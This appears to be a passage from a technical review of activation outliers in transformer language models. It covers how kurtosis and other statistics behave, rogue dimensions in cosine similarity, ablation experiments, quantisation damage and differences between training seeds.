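### One outlier among 4,096 activations

The figures in this table are calculated rather than measured in a trained model. They describe a token whose 4,096 activations (the width of LLaMA-2-7B) are drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, except for one, which is replaced with a larger value, a.

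| Measure | No outlier | a = 20 | a = 100 | a = 1,000 | a = 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Quartiles | ±0.67 | ±0.67 | ±0.67 | ±0.67 | ±0.67 |
| Scaled MAD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean | 0 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| Standard deviation | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.85 | 15.7 | 156 |
| Max-to-median ratio | 5.6 | 30 | 148 | 1,483 | 14,826 |
| Kurtosis | 3 | 35 | 2,061 | 4,061 | 4,094 |

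The quartiles shift by at most one place in the sorted list, which is less than 0.001 here.

The kurtosis row follows from two averages. Without the outlier, the average square is 1 and the average fourth power is 3. The outlier adds a²/d to the first and a⁴/d to the second. It moves the mean by only a/d, which is small enough to ignore, so

kurtosis ≈ (3 + a⁴/d) / (1 + a²/d)²

For a = 100, this gives 24,417 / 11.84, or about 2,062, compared with an exact value of 2,061.

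The outlier's contribution to the kurtosis grows as a⁴ while a is well below √d, which is 64 here, because the denominator stays near 1. An activation of 10.5 is enough to nearly double the kurtosis. When a is well above √d, the a⁴ terms in the numerator and denominator cancel, and the kurtosis levels off near d. It reaches half that limit when a is about 1.55√d, or 99.

Kurtosis therefore detects moderate outliers well but is a poor measure of huge ones. An activation of 20 raises the standard deviation by only 5% but multiplies the kurtosis by more than 11.

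Many trained models are in the flat range, where kurtosis changes little as the outlier grows. The ratios in Chen and colleagues' survey ran from about 280 to about 22,300. In a token with 4,096 otherwise Gaussian activations, those two ratios would give kurtoses of about 3,300 and 4,094, so an 80-fold difference in the size of the outlier would produce a 24% difference in kurtosis.

### When outliers multiply

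Now let k activations have the size a, half of them positive and half negative. Each adds the same amount to both averages:

kurtosis ≈ (3 + k·a⁴/d) / (1 + k·a²/d)²

As a grows, the kurtosis approaches d/k. Ten very large outliers give a kurtosis of about 410, and a hundred give about 41. With 1,365 of them, a third of the token's dimensions, the kurtosis is 3, the same as for a Gaussian with no outliers. A fall in kurtosis during training could therefore mean that the outliers shrank or that more dimensions became outliers.

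With smaller outliers, the kurtosis rises and then falls as their number grows. At a = 20, it is about 35 with one outlier, 101 with ten and 34 with a hundred. It peaks where the squares of the outliers add up to about as much as the squares of everything else. A kurtosis of about 35 is therefore consistent with either one outlier or a hundred. The max-to-median ratio is also nearly the same in both cases (30 and 29), but a list of the ten largest activations distinguishes them.

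### Wider models score higher

The limit near d also affects comparisons between models. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, work this out for a token of the form

x = α·e + z

where e is the unit vector along one axis, α is the size of the outlier and z is standard Gaussian noise. If α stays fixed while the width D grows, the outlier becomes a smaller part of the token and the kurtosis returns to 3. In the models they trained, however, the largest activation exceeded the width. They therefore set α = D, which they regard as conservative, and the exact expression for the kurtosis simplifies to

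D − 4 + 12/D − 6/D²

For large D this grows linearly with the width, so they expect larger models with the same architecture to have higher kurtosis.

The approximation above remains proportional to D even if α grows only as fast as √D. With α = c√D, it gives about D·c⁴/(1 + c²)², which is D/4 at c = 1. This weaker assumption helps the argument because α is measured in standard deviations of the ordinary activations, whereas Kaul and colleagues compare D with raw activations, whose ordinary values need not have a standard deviation of 1.

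Their measurements fit the derivation well. They trained GPT-2 models of four sizes on web text and computed the kurtosis across each token's dimensions at each layer. The table gives averages over layers, with the first token of each text listed separately. The percentages are calculated from their figures.

| Parameters | Width | Largest activation, first token | Kurtosis, first token | Share of width | Kurtosis, other tokens | Share of width |
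|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 million | 512 | 1,856 | 314 | 61% | 78 | 15% |
| 130 million | 768 | 7,018 | 515 | 67% | 142 | 18% |
| 350 million | 1,024 | 40,196 | 820 | 80% | 162 | 16% |
| 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 56,798 | 1,657 | 81% | 352 | 17% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the first token's largest activation grew 31-fold, but its kurtosis grew only about fivefold, close to the fourfold growth in width. On the other tokens, the largest activation grew 26-fold, while the kurtosis stayed between 15% and 18% of the width. A plot of kurtosis against model size would rise steadily, mostly because of the growth in width. The models also differ in how many steps they were trained for.

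Dividing the kurtosis by d makes models of different widths easier to compare, but it does not restore the information about size that the kurtosis loses near its limit.

### One sink token, five answers

So far the kurtosis has described a single token, but papers usually report one number per layer and combine the tokens in different ways. Elhage and colleagues, Hernández-Cano and colleagues, and Kaul and colleagues compute a kurtosis for each token and then average. He and colleagues average over tokens to get a size for each dimension before computing the kurtosis. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) compute a kurtosis for each dimension across tokens and then average over the dimensions. One can also pool every activation in the layer and compute a single kurtosis.

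The choice can change the result by a factor of tens of thousands. Consider texts of 1,000 tokens in which every activation is standard Gaussian, except that the first token has one activation of 1,000, always in the same dimension. With d = 4,096, the calculations are:

- **Each token separately.** The first token has a kurtosis of 4,061 and the other 999 have about 3, so the median is 3 and the mean is 7.1.
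- **RMS kurtosis.** The affected dimension has a mean square of 1,001 and the others have 1. The average of the squared mean squares is about 245.6, the overall mean square is 1.244, and 245.6 / 1.244² is 159.
- **All activations pooled.** The average fourth power is about 244,144, which gives a kurtosis of about 158,000.
- **Each dimension separately.** The affected dimension has a kurtosis of 996 over the tokens and the other 4,095 have about 3, so the mean is 3.2.

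The next table repeats the calculation for shorter and longer texts. The last column replaces the massive activation with an outlier dimension that stays near 50 on every token, varying by about 1.

| Convention | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | Outlier dimension near 50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Per token, then median | 3 | 3 | 3 | 590 |
| Per token, then mean | 44 | 7.1 | 3.4 | 590 |
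| RMS kurtosis | 2,060 | 159 | 3.3 | 590 |
| All activations pooled | 206,000 | 158,000 | 23,300 | 590 |
| Per dimension, then mean | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 3 |

RMS kurtosis falls from about 2,060 to 3.3 as the texts get longer, although the massive activation stays the same. The first token makes up a smaller share of a longer text, so it contributes less to the size of its dimension. Per-dimension kurtosis rises instead, because the same activation becomes rarer among the values in its dimension. Two papers that measured the same model on texts of different lengths could therefore disagree about the level of kurtosis, and even about whether it rises or falls. When a dimension is large on every token, text length makes no difference, and four of the five conventions agree.

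The fifth convention misses the outlier dimension completely, which weakens one of Muhtar and colleagues' conclusions. They attribute the small contribution of later layers in deep models partly to variance that accumulates from layer to layer. To test whether outlier dimensions cause this growth, they compared per-dimension kurtosis across layers. Kurtosis was higher in early layers than in deep ones, so they concluded that outliers do not drive the variance.

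But they compute variance across the dimensions of each token and kurtosis across the tokens within each dimension. In the example above, the outlier dimension raises the variance of every token from 1 to 1.61 but leaves the per-dimension kurtosis at 3. Their conclusion may still be correct, but kurtosis across dimensions would have tested it more directly.

Some papers do not state how the activations were pooled, but the kurtosis value can sometimes rule out a method. Kaliaperumal's figure of 271 for layer 11 of BERT is probably not an RMS kurtosis. The top 1% of the 768 dimensions held 55% of the energy there, and even if a single dimension held all of that 55%, the RMS kurtosis would be only about 768 × 0.55², or 232. Neither a per-token nor an RMS kurtosis can exceed the width d, so the figure of roughly 20,000 for LLaMA-2-7B (d = 4,096), from Sun and colleagues' data, cannot be either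 one.

### The first token and the others

Trained models show the same gap between one token and the average. In a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 that Kaul and colleagues trained to follow instructions, the kurtosis was 564.75 for the first token and 69.31 for the average token. In Llama-3.1-8B, they were 1,227 and 55. The averages alone would make the two models look similar, although the first token's kurtosis is more than twice as high in Llama.

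Reporting the first token separately also helped Kaul and colleagues identify two causes. They changed two parts of the training:

- **Softmax-1** replaces the function that turns attention scores into weights. It adds 1 to the denominator, so the weights no longer have to sum to one and an attention head can give almost no weight to any token.
- **OrthoAdam** rotates the gradient of each parameter with a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back. It resembles SOAP, but its rotations are random instead of learned.

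They applied each change alone and both together to a GPT-2 with 130 million parameters.

| Training | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard softmax and Adam | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| Softmax-1 only | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| OrthoAdam only | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| Both | 10.1 | 7.3 |

Softmax-1 removed about two thirds of the first token's kurtosis but did not reduce that of the other tokens. OrthoAdam showed nearly the opposite pattern. Averaging kurtosis over all tokens hides the effect of softmax-1. For texts of 256 tokens, the longest these models handled in training, the average is 143.0 with standard training and 144.3 with softmax-1.

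In a separate set of shorter runs, Kaul and colleagues compared optimisers on models about ten times the size of the TinyStories model. With softmax-1 and a normalisation step that has one learned scale for the whole vector, kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 5.0 with SGD plus momentum, 3.2 with plain SGD and 3.0 with OrthoAdam. When they restored LayerNorm with a learned scale for each dimension, kurtosis with OrthoAdam was 188. As in He and colleagues' experiments, the optimiser and the architecture both affect kurtosis.

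The largest activation was 43.5 in the OrthoAdam run and 17.8 in the run with SGD plus momentum. OrthoAdam's kurtosis was still lower, probably because its ordinary activations were larger too.

### Cosine similarity

Outlier dimensions also distort comparisons between tokens. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If one dimension has the value a on every token and the rest are independent standard Gaussians, the cosine similarity of two unrelated tokens is about

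w = a² / (a² + d)

This is also the dimension's share of each vector's squared length. With d = 4,096, w is 0.09 for a = 20, 0.71 for a = 100 and 0.996 for a = 1,000. Once the outlier supplies most of the fourth moment, the kurtosis is close to d·w², so kurtosis and cosine similarity both depend on w. A dimension like this affects the cosine similarity of every pair of tokens, unlike a massive activation on one sink token.

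Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one or a few dimensions, which they called rogue dimensions, can dominate cosine similarity in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each with 768 dimensions. They split the cosine similarity of two vectors u and v into one contribution per dimension, u_i·v_i / (‖u‖‖v‖), and averaged each contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In the last layer of GPT-2, three dimensions supplied 97% of the average similarity of 0.885. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension supplied at least 99%.

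A dimension with a large constant value would push every similarity towards 1, but the other dimensions would still largely determine how pairs rank. Timkey and van Schijndel also tested whether rogue dimensions determine which pairs look alike, by removing the top dimensions and correlating the new similarities with the original ones. The table gives r², the share of the variation in the original similarities that the remaining dimensions explain.

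| Model and layer | One dimension removed | Three removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-2, last layer | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| RoBERTa, last layer | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| BERT, last layer | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| XLNet, last layer | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Word2Vec | 0.998 | 0.993 |

In the last layer of XLNet, removing one of the 768 dimensions changes the similarities almost completely. Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, does not have this problem.

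### Repairing the comparison

Timkey and van Schijndel tried four ways of correcting the vectors and compared the resulting similarities with human ratings of word pairs from four datasets. Standardising worked best. It subtracts each dimension's mean over a body of text and divides by its standard deviation, so every dimension has the same variance. It improved on the original vectors everywhere except in BERT's early layers.

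Subtracting only the mean failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also had very high variance. Subtracting the mean and removing the top seven principal components generally helped but left the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 almost as poor as before.

The fourth repair was to replace each activation by its rank within the vector, which makes the comparison a Spearman correlation. This helped in every layer of every model, though often less than standardising did. Ranking limits outliers as a median does, because the largest activation gets the top rank whether it is 5 or 1,000. A dimension that ranks first in both vectors contributes only about 3/d to their rank correlation, or 0.004 at a width of 768, but it can contribute nearly all of their cosine similarity. Ranking also needs no statistics from other texts.

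Standardising works so well because the standard deviation is sensitive to outliers. Suppose a dimension has the value 1,000 on one token in a thousand and is standard Gaussian on the rest. Its standard deviation is about 32, so standardising reduces the massive activation to about 32. With d = 4,096, the activation then contributes about 20% of the token's squared length. Dividing by the scaled MAD would leave it at 1,000, or 99.6% of the squared length. But standardising also shrinks the dimension's ordinary values to about 0.03, which nearly removes the dimension from comparisons between ordinary tokens.

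*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes another difficulty with standardising, which removes the bias towards high similarities but, in high dimensions, leaves the values bunched near zero and hard to tell apart. For independent Gaussian vectors with 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation of the cosine similarity is 1/√4,096, or 0.016. The rankings can still be useful, since standardising improved the ones that Timkey and van Schijndel scored. But a similarity of 0.1 can be notable after standardising, so cutoffs chosen for the original vectors no longer apply.

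### Rogue dimensions since 2021

The 2021 results came from small models, of which only GPT-2 and XLNet could generate text from left to right. Parupudi (2026) ran a much wider test in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, using 19 models of up to 7 billion parameters, 19 similarity measures and seven datasets of sentence pairs. Parupudi recorded the share of total variance in each model's largest dimension and called a model crowded if this share exceeded 1%.

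In the ten models that were not crowded, the best alternative to cosine similarity improved the correlation with the datasets' labels by only 0.001 on average. In the nine crowded models, it improved the correlation by 0.055, or about 20%. Ranking alone accounted for 0.053 of that gain. Manhattan distance, which sums absolute differences instead of squares, improved the correlation by 0.028. Across the 19 models, the variance share correlated at 0.95 with the size of the gain.

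Training could also explain which models gained from the alternatives to cosine similarity, because most models trained specifically for sentence comparison were not crowded, but two exceptions count against this. E5-Mistral was crowded and gained from the alternatives despite having that training. Multilingual BERT was not crowded and did not gain, even though it lacked the training. When Parupudi removed the directions with the most variance, cosine similarity recovered in the crowded models and the advantage of the alternatives nearly vanished. Parupudi notes that this does not cleanly prove the cause, because removing those directions also deletes anything else they contain.

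The 1% threshold is fairly low. It is about eight times an equal share with 768 dimensions and 41 times with 4,096, so it is relatively stricter for wide models. Chakraborty and colleagues examined eight language models and found that the largest dimension held about 9% of the last-layer variance on average. Most of those models would probably count as crowded, although Chakraborty and colleagues measured single tokens and Parupudi measured vectors for whole sentences.

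Newer models still have rogue dimensions. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports a handful of dimensions 10 to 100 times the median size in every transformer it examines. They complicate the paper's predictions of how activations change from layer to layer, because each block first divides a token's vector by a scale computed from all its dimensions. A small relative error in a rogue dimension therefore changes every other normalised activation. In the Gaussian example, a 1% error in the outlier changes the others by about w × 1%, which is 0.09% for an outlier of 20 and almost 1% for an outlier of 1,000.

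## What the outliers do, and which measures track it

An outlier can have a huge effect on a statistic but hardly any on the model's predictions. Medians and quantiles leave out part of the model's computation if outliers contribute to it, but if outliers are only by-products of training, a kurtosis of several hundred mostly describes those by-products.

Researchers usually test what outliers do by ablation, setting some activations to zero and measuring how much worse the model performs. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva and colleagues, 2021) linked the removal of a few extreme dimensions to a general loss of performance. According to McClendon and colleagues, Sun and colleagues later proposed that massive activations serve as fixed biases in attention, and found that models with explicit, learnable bias parameters did not form them.

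### Outlier dimensions and frequent tokens

Macocco and colleagues ablated the outlier dimensions in the last layer of eight models and measured how often each model predicted the next token correctly. The z-scores are averages over each model's outlier dimensions.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | z-score | Accuracy, intact (%) | Accuracy, outlier dimensions at zero (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
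| Stable-12B | 23 | 9.2 | 49.4 | 30.2 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 8.8 | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| OLMo2-13B | 24 | 10.8 | 52.1 | 41.0 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 9.8 | 43.0 | 34.3 |
| Llama-8B | 12 | 11.9 | 49.2 | 41.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 9.6 | 46.6 | 41.9 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 17.2 | 48.4 | 48.0 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 29.1 | 42.7 | 42.5 |

Setting the same number of random dimensions to zero never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%.

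In five of the models, the outlier dimensions make the model more likely to predict frequent tokens. Removing them from Pythia-12B raised the number of different tokens it predicted over the 50,000 passages from 7,504 to 11,116. When Macocco and colleagues kept only its 36 outlier dimensions, the model predicted 195 different tokens, and it predicted "the" in almost a third of the passages. Its predictions were still correct 4.7% of the time, because "the" and "a" make up 7.5% of the correct answers.

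A model scores each candidate token by multiplying every last-layer activation by a weight for that token and summing the products, so one can separate the outliers' contribution from the rest. In Pythia-12B, the outlier dimensions add about 5 to the score of "the", even in passages where the model predicts "States". An advantage of 5 multiplies a token's odds by about 150. The other dimensions must outweigh that advantage whenever a rarer token fits better, so Macocco and colleagues compare the outlier dimensions to a constant term.

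Pythia-12B began to favor frequent tokens before most of its outlier dimensions appeared. At step 500 of training it had only one, yet it already overpredicted words such as "the" and "of". By step 4,000 it had 38, but ablating them reduced accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 3.3 at step 16,000. The existing preference seems to have become dependent on these dimensions later in training. BERT may work differently. Macocco and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Puccetti and colleagues in which BERT tended to predict more frequent tokens after its extreme dimensions were removed, although that study also used other criteria to identify them.

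The size of the outliers is a poor guide to how much a model relies on them. OPT-13B and Gemma-9B have the highest z-scores in the table and lose almost no accuracy. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between z-score and lost accuracy is −0.81, while the correlation between the number of outlier dimensions and lost accuracy is 0.62. Eight models are too few to separate the effects of size and number, since the models with the most extreme outliers also have the fewest. But size can mislead because large contributions can cancel. In OPT-13B, the outliers' contributions to the score of the token they most favour add up to almost zero. No statistic computed from activations alone can detect this, because the cancellation depends on the weights applied to them.

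### Removing one sink dimension, or three

Ablating one dimension at a time can understate the effect of a group. McClendon and colleagues took Pythia-410M at step 16,000 and set the sink token's leading dimensions to zero at every layer. Zeroing any one of the top three lowered the average attention to the first token by 0.004 to 0.015. Zeroing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. Zeroing random dimensions had a negligible effect. The three dimensions therefore seem to compensate for one another.

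The test used one 256-token sequence and an early checkpoint. The top three dimensions held 55% of the sink token's squared length at step 16,000 but 99% by the end of training, so the results could differ in the finished model.

McClendon and colleagues also tested whether the outliers serve a function in training. Many later tokens attend to the sink, so it collects gradients from all of them. The normalisation step divides a token's vector by its root-mean-square (RMS) size, and the gradient passing back through that step shrinks in the same proportion. A large sink vector therefore keeps the accumulated gradient small.

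In their 51-million-parameter model, they removed the largest dimension and six other large ones, one at a time, and multiplied the sink's RMS size by the length of its gradient each time. The product was 0.94 without the largest dimension and between 0.89 and 0.95 without one of the others. The gradient therefore shrinks as the RMS size of the whole vector grows, whichever dimensions contribute to that size. A summary used to track this effect should be sensitive to outliers. If one activation in 4,096 is 1,000 and the others are 1, the RMS size is about 16 and the median is 1, so the median would not show that the outlier makes the gradient about 16 times smaller.

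### A constant and its variation

Setting a dimension to zero removes two things at once. If μ is the dimension's average over tokens and σ its standard deviation, its average squared activation is

μ² + σ²

If an outlier dimension has a mean μ near 50 and a standard deviation σ of about 1, its mean square is μ² + σ², or about 2,500 + 1. Zeroing the dimension removes both terms, while replacing every value with μ removes only the variance.

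Nazari, Tumma and colleagues (2026) tried both on models with 1.3 billion parameters in *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think*. They trained eleven models that differed only in how they pass information between tokens. Two used ordinary softmax attention, and the other nine used linear recurrences, which replace the stored record of all earlier tokens with a fixed-size running summary. The softmax models developed one dominant dimension in the residual stream, whose size was nearly constant across tokens and layers.

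The table shows perplexity after interventions on the dominant dimension where it enters attention or the mechanism that replaces attention. Queries and keys determine which positions a token attends to, and values are the information it receives from them. The last model is a recurrence with decay, so the influence of earlier tokens gradually fades.

| Model | Intact | Deleted for queries and keys | Deleted for values | Deleted for all three | Replaced by its average |
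|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Softmax | 15.66 | 280.51 | 16.86 | 448.70 | 16.89 |
| Softmax, normalised queries and keys | 15.66 | 81.30 | 17.18 | 76.61 | 16.08 |
| Linear attention, no decay | 17.93 | 21.23 | 18.20 | 23.62 | 19.81 |
| Recurrence with decay | 15.86 | 16.64 | 15.98 | 18.81 | 16.26 |

In the first model, deleting the dimension multiplies perplexity by almost 29, while replacing it with its average adds only 1.23 to perplexity. Deletion raises the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, by 3.36, and replacement raises it by 0.08, so the constant part of the dimension accounts for about 98% of the increase caused by deletion.

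A simplified calculation shows what a constant can do in attention. Suppose it adds the same vector b to every query and the same vector a to every key. The score between query q and key k becomes

(q + b)·(k + a) = q·k + b·k + q·a + b·a

For a given query, the last two terms are the same for every key, so they drop out when softmax turns the scores into weights. The term b·k remains and gives some tokens a fixed advantage whatever the query is, which a head needs to attend to a sink. In these models, position encoding makes the last two terms depend on distance, so they can matter too. Nazari and colleagues also interpret the constant as a useful bias for the queries and keys.

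### What variance leaves out

The last layer of GPT-2 fits this pattern. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) found that two directions carry 90% of the variance there. Setting every token's value along both directions to the average did not hurt performance on the passage that Quemy shows. But when Quemy kept the 32 directions with the most variance, which hold 99% of the total, and set everything else to its average, perplexity rose from 29.3 to 269.

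Quemy also pushed last-layer vectors a fixed distance in various directions and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For a small push δ, the divergence is about

½ δᵀGδ, where G = Wᵀ E[diag(p) − ppᵀ] W

Here W is the matrix that turns the vector into token scores, p is the list of predicted probabilities, and E averages over tokens. The eight directions that G ranks highest moved the output by 6.0 nats on average, and eight random directions moved it by 0.56. The eight directions with the most variance moved it by 0.12, less than the random ones.

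Variance over tokens is therefore a misleading measure of these outliers, because it subtracts the average that the softmax models depend on and keeps only the variation they can largely do without. A dimension fixed at 50 adds nothing to the covariance matrix, the principal components or the participation ratio. RMS kurtosis and the max-to-median ratio do reflect it, since neither subtracts a dimension's average over tokens. Reporting μ and σ separately for the largest dimensions would show both the average and the variation.

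The average is not always a safe replacement. It badly damaged Qwen-2.5-7B when Delisle and Tan applied it along PC1, which in that model mainly separates a few tokens with very long vectors, the sinks, from the rest, so the average matches neither group. The paper's figures imply that the sinks lie about 220 times as far out along PC1 as the typical size of everything outside it. Using the average then shifts every ordinary token by about four times that size and moves the sinks almost all the way to where the ordinary tokens were. The layer also matters, because Delisle and Tan intervened in the middle of the network, where later attention layers still need to attend to the sinks, whereas GPT-2's last layer feeds only the final prediction step.

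When a dimension is large on every token, its average may account for most of its function. But the function of a massive activation that appears on only a few tokens lies in the difference between those tokens and the rest, so capturing it would require separate averages for the two groups.

### Predicting the cost of low-precision activations

Quantisation rounds a model's numbers so they can be stored in fewer bits, which saves memory and time. It offers a practical test of the measures, because a useful measure should predict how much accuracy the model loses to rounding.

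Results from 8-bit quantisation support using kurtosis to track the harm outliers do. He et al. quantised both the weights and the activations of models with 125 million parameters. Perplexity rose from 16.00 to 63.4 in a model with the standard block trained with Adam, but only from 14.71 to 14.87 in one with their Outlier Protected block trained with SOAP. RMS kurtosis was 1.2 in the Outlier Protected model and at least 25.6 in every standard block they trained with AdamW. The two quantised models differ in both architecture and optimiser, so kurtosis may not be the only reason quantisation harmed one more than the other.

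*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2026) compares three 24-layer models, one without residual connections. KL Shampoo is an optimiser of the same general type as SOAP. The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, and the last three columns show results with 8-bit weights.

| Model | Full precision (%) | 12-bit activations (%) | 8-bit activations (%) | 6-bit activations (%) |
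|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Residual, AdamW | 44.9 | 37.8 | 36.9 | 38.0 |
| Residual, KL Shampoo | 45.2 | 45.3 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| No residual, KL Shampoo | 43.5 | 43.3 | 42.9 | 41.4 |

Excess kurtosis was highest in the first model, lower but still high in the second, and near zero in the third. The losses follow that order at 8 bits, while at 12 bits only the first model loses more than a fraction of a point. At 6 bits, the first model scores higher than the second only because of one benchmark of yes-or-no questions. They score 61.9% and 38.0% on it, as would be expected if one nearly always answered yes and the other no. On the other seven benchmarks, both average about 34.5%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. Since both models have already failed at 6 bits, their order there is not evidence about kurtosis.

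Nazari and colleagues quantized eleven models down to 4 bits. They report that residual-stream kurtosis closely tracks the resulting damage across the models, although they give no correlation coefficient. The percentages below are increases in perplexity.

| Model | 4-bit weights only | 4-bit activations only | Both | Both, after rotation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Softmax | 5.5 | 69.0 | 98.4 | 10.6 |
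| Softmax, normalised queries and keys | 5.6 | 65.2 | 92.3 | 11.1 |
| Linear attention, no decay | 6.3 | 76.9 | 111.4 | 12.5 |
| Recurrence with decay | 4.5 | 32.1 | 45.0 | 9.3 |

Most of the damage comes from quantizing the activations. At 4 bits, with levels from −7 to 7, more than half of a token's activations round to zero if its max-to-median ratio is above 14. At 8 bits, the ratio would have to be above 254. The ratio is therefore also a plausible predictor of the damage, but Nazari and colleagues compare the damage with kurtosis, so their results do not show which predicts it better.

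The rotations in the last column spread large values over many dimensions without changing the full-precision model's predictions. Rotating only the residual stream reduced the increase from 98.4% to 36.7% in the softmax model, but only from 45.0% to 32.6% in the recurrence with decay. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the rotation changes only the outliers' alignment with the axes.

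It also shows that predicting rounding damage is different from detecting whether an outlier has a function. After the rotation, kurtosis should be near 3, yet the constant bias still has its effect, now spread over many dimensions. The deletion results support the same distinction. 4-bit rounding harms the linear attention model most, but deleting the dominant dimension harms it far less than it harms the softmax models. Rounding harms the two softmax models almost equally, but deletion raises perplexity to 449 in one and 77 in the other.

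### Weights are a separate case

Weight kurtosis can move in the opposite direction from the damage. In *When Flat Minima Fail*, Armstrong (2026) rounded only the weights of Pythia-160M at all 154 public checkpoints and measured kurtosis at 16 of them. Each group of 128 weights had its own 4-bit scale.

| Training step | Perplexity at full precision | Increase at 4 bits (%) | Increase at 8 bits (%) |
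|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 40.1 | 6.8 | 0.04 |
| 77,000 | 33.4 | 12.7 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 34.0 | 47.0 | 0.20 |
| 120,000 | 34.9 | 158.4 | 0.56 |
| 143,000 | 35.3 | 517.1 | 0.79 |

The excess kurtosis of the weights rose from 1.2 to 27.9 by about step 87,000, then fell to 3.3 by the end. The damage from 4-bit rounding grew fastest while kurtosis was falling. Armstrong concludes that accumulating weight outliers cannot explain the collapse. The correlation in that phase is weak (−0.26) and comes from one small model, but outliers are unlikely to be the main cause, given a kurtosis of only 3.3 alongside a 517% increase in perplexity.

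Armstrong calls 8-bit rounding immune to the problem and suggests that late training moves weights to values that the 4-bit grid represents badly. The table also fits a simpler explanation, that the model became more sensitive to errors of any kind. From step 77,000 to the end, the rise in loss from 8-bit rounding grew sevenfold. A 4-bit grid has steps 17 times as wide as an 8-bit grid over the same range, so its squared rounding error is about 290 times as large. At the last checkpoint, 4-bit rounding raised the loss about 230 times as much as 8-bit rounding did. The two ratios are only roughly comparable because the schemes group the weights differently. Kurtosis describes the shape of the weight distribution, so it cannot measure a change in sensitivity.

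Armstrong notes that studies linking outliers to 4-bit damage quantise activations as well as weights, so the findings need not conflict. Weight outliers and activation outliers can even develop in opposite directions. While weight kurtosis was falling in Pythia-160M, the max-to-median ratio of activations was usually still rising in the middle layers of the Pythia models that Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues studied. If a paper reports "kurtosis" without specifying weights or activations, readers can't tell what the measure predicts.

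### Artifact or function

He et al. ask whether outliers are an artifact of certain design choices or essential for the best performance. Good evidence supports each side.

One piece of evidence that outliers serve a function is that removing a few dimensions out of thousands ruins some models. Another is that outliers can re-form after they are removed. When McClendon and colleagues erased the weights that write a massive activation and resumed training, the model rebuilt it, and Vemula's models formed a new outlier in the protected stream. The experiment with explicit bias parameters suggests that massive activations serve a specific function, because they did not form when the model had those parameters to serve it instead.

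Those who consider outliers an artifact can point to models that do well without extreme ones. He and colleagues' Outlier Protected model matched the standard model's perplexity at 1.2 billion parameters. McClendon and colleagues cite a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens with a different optimiser, and which did not develop the usual outliers. They also describe an experiment in which Yihong Chen, Lin and Yao weakened the gradients flowing through attention values. Massive activations shrank but attention sinks remained, so a sink does not require a massive activation. Ji and colleagues offer a reason why outliers might persist without being useful. Mixing many dimensions pulls activations towards a Gaussian, but a residual connection also carries each dimension forward unmixed, which preserves its extremes.

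Much of the disagreement comes from testing different claims. Ablation tests what a trained model depends on, while retraining tests whether it could have learned an alternative. The bias parameters support both sides, because they imply that massive activations serve a real function and that a model can perform it in other ways. Nazari and colleagues suggest that decay is one of those ways. Decay already lets a recurrence concentrate on a subset of tokens, which might explain the weaker outliers in those models, but they did not test this.

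The view that outliers are an artifact is strongest where an alternative design reduces them without hurting accuracy or training speed, and designs differ in this respect. The model without residual connections scored 1.7 percentage points below the best residual model at full precision, and it trained at 1.7 steps per second, compared with 4.8 for the residual model with AdamW. The Outlier Protected model still has outliers, which are much smaller than usual but may serve some of the same functions.

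## What changes between training seeds

Most comparisons between designs so far use one training run per design. Each run depends on a seed, the number that fixes its initial weights and the order of its data. If a statistic varies a lot between seeds, a difference between two designs may be due only to their seeds. Training the same architecture with several seeds also helps show which properties of the activations recur across runs and which are specific to one run.

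### Which dimensions become outliers

McClendon and colleagues compared the sink token's three largest dimensions in models with the same architecture and training data but different seeds.

| Model | Seed | Three largest dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 51 million parameters | 1337 | 207, 399, 308 |
| 51 million parameters | 2024 | 263, 114, 399 |
| Pythia-410M | Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Pythia-410M | 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
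| Pythia-410M | 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

No two of the three Pythia-410M runs share a dimension, as chance would predict. The model has 1,024 dimensions, so if each run's three were random, the probability that any two runs shared one would be about 2.6%. The two smaller models, with 512 dimensions, share dimension 399, which would happen by chance in fewer than 2% of such pairs.

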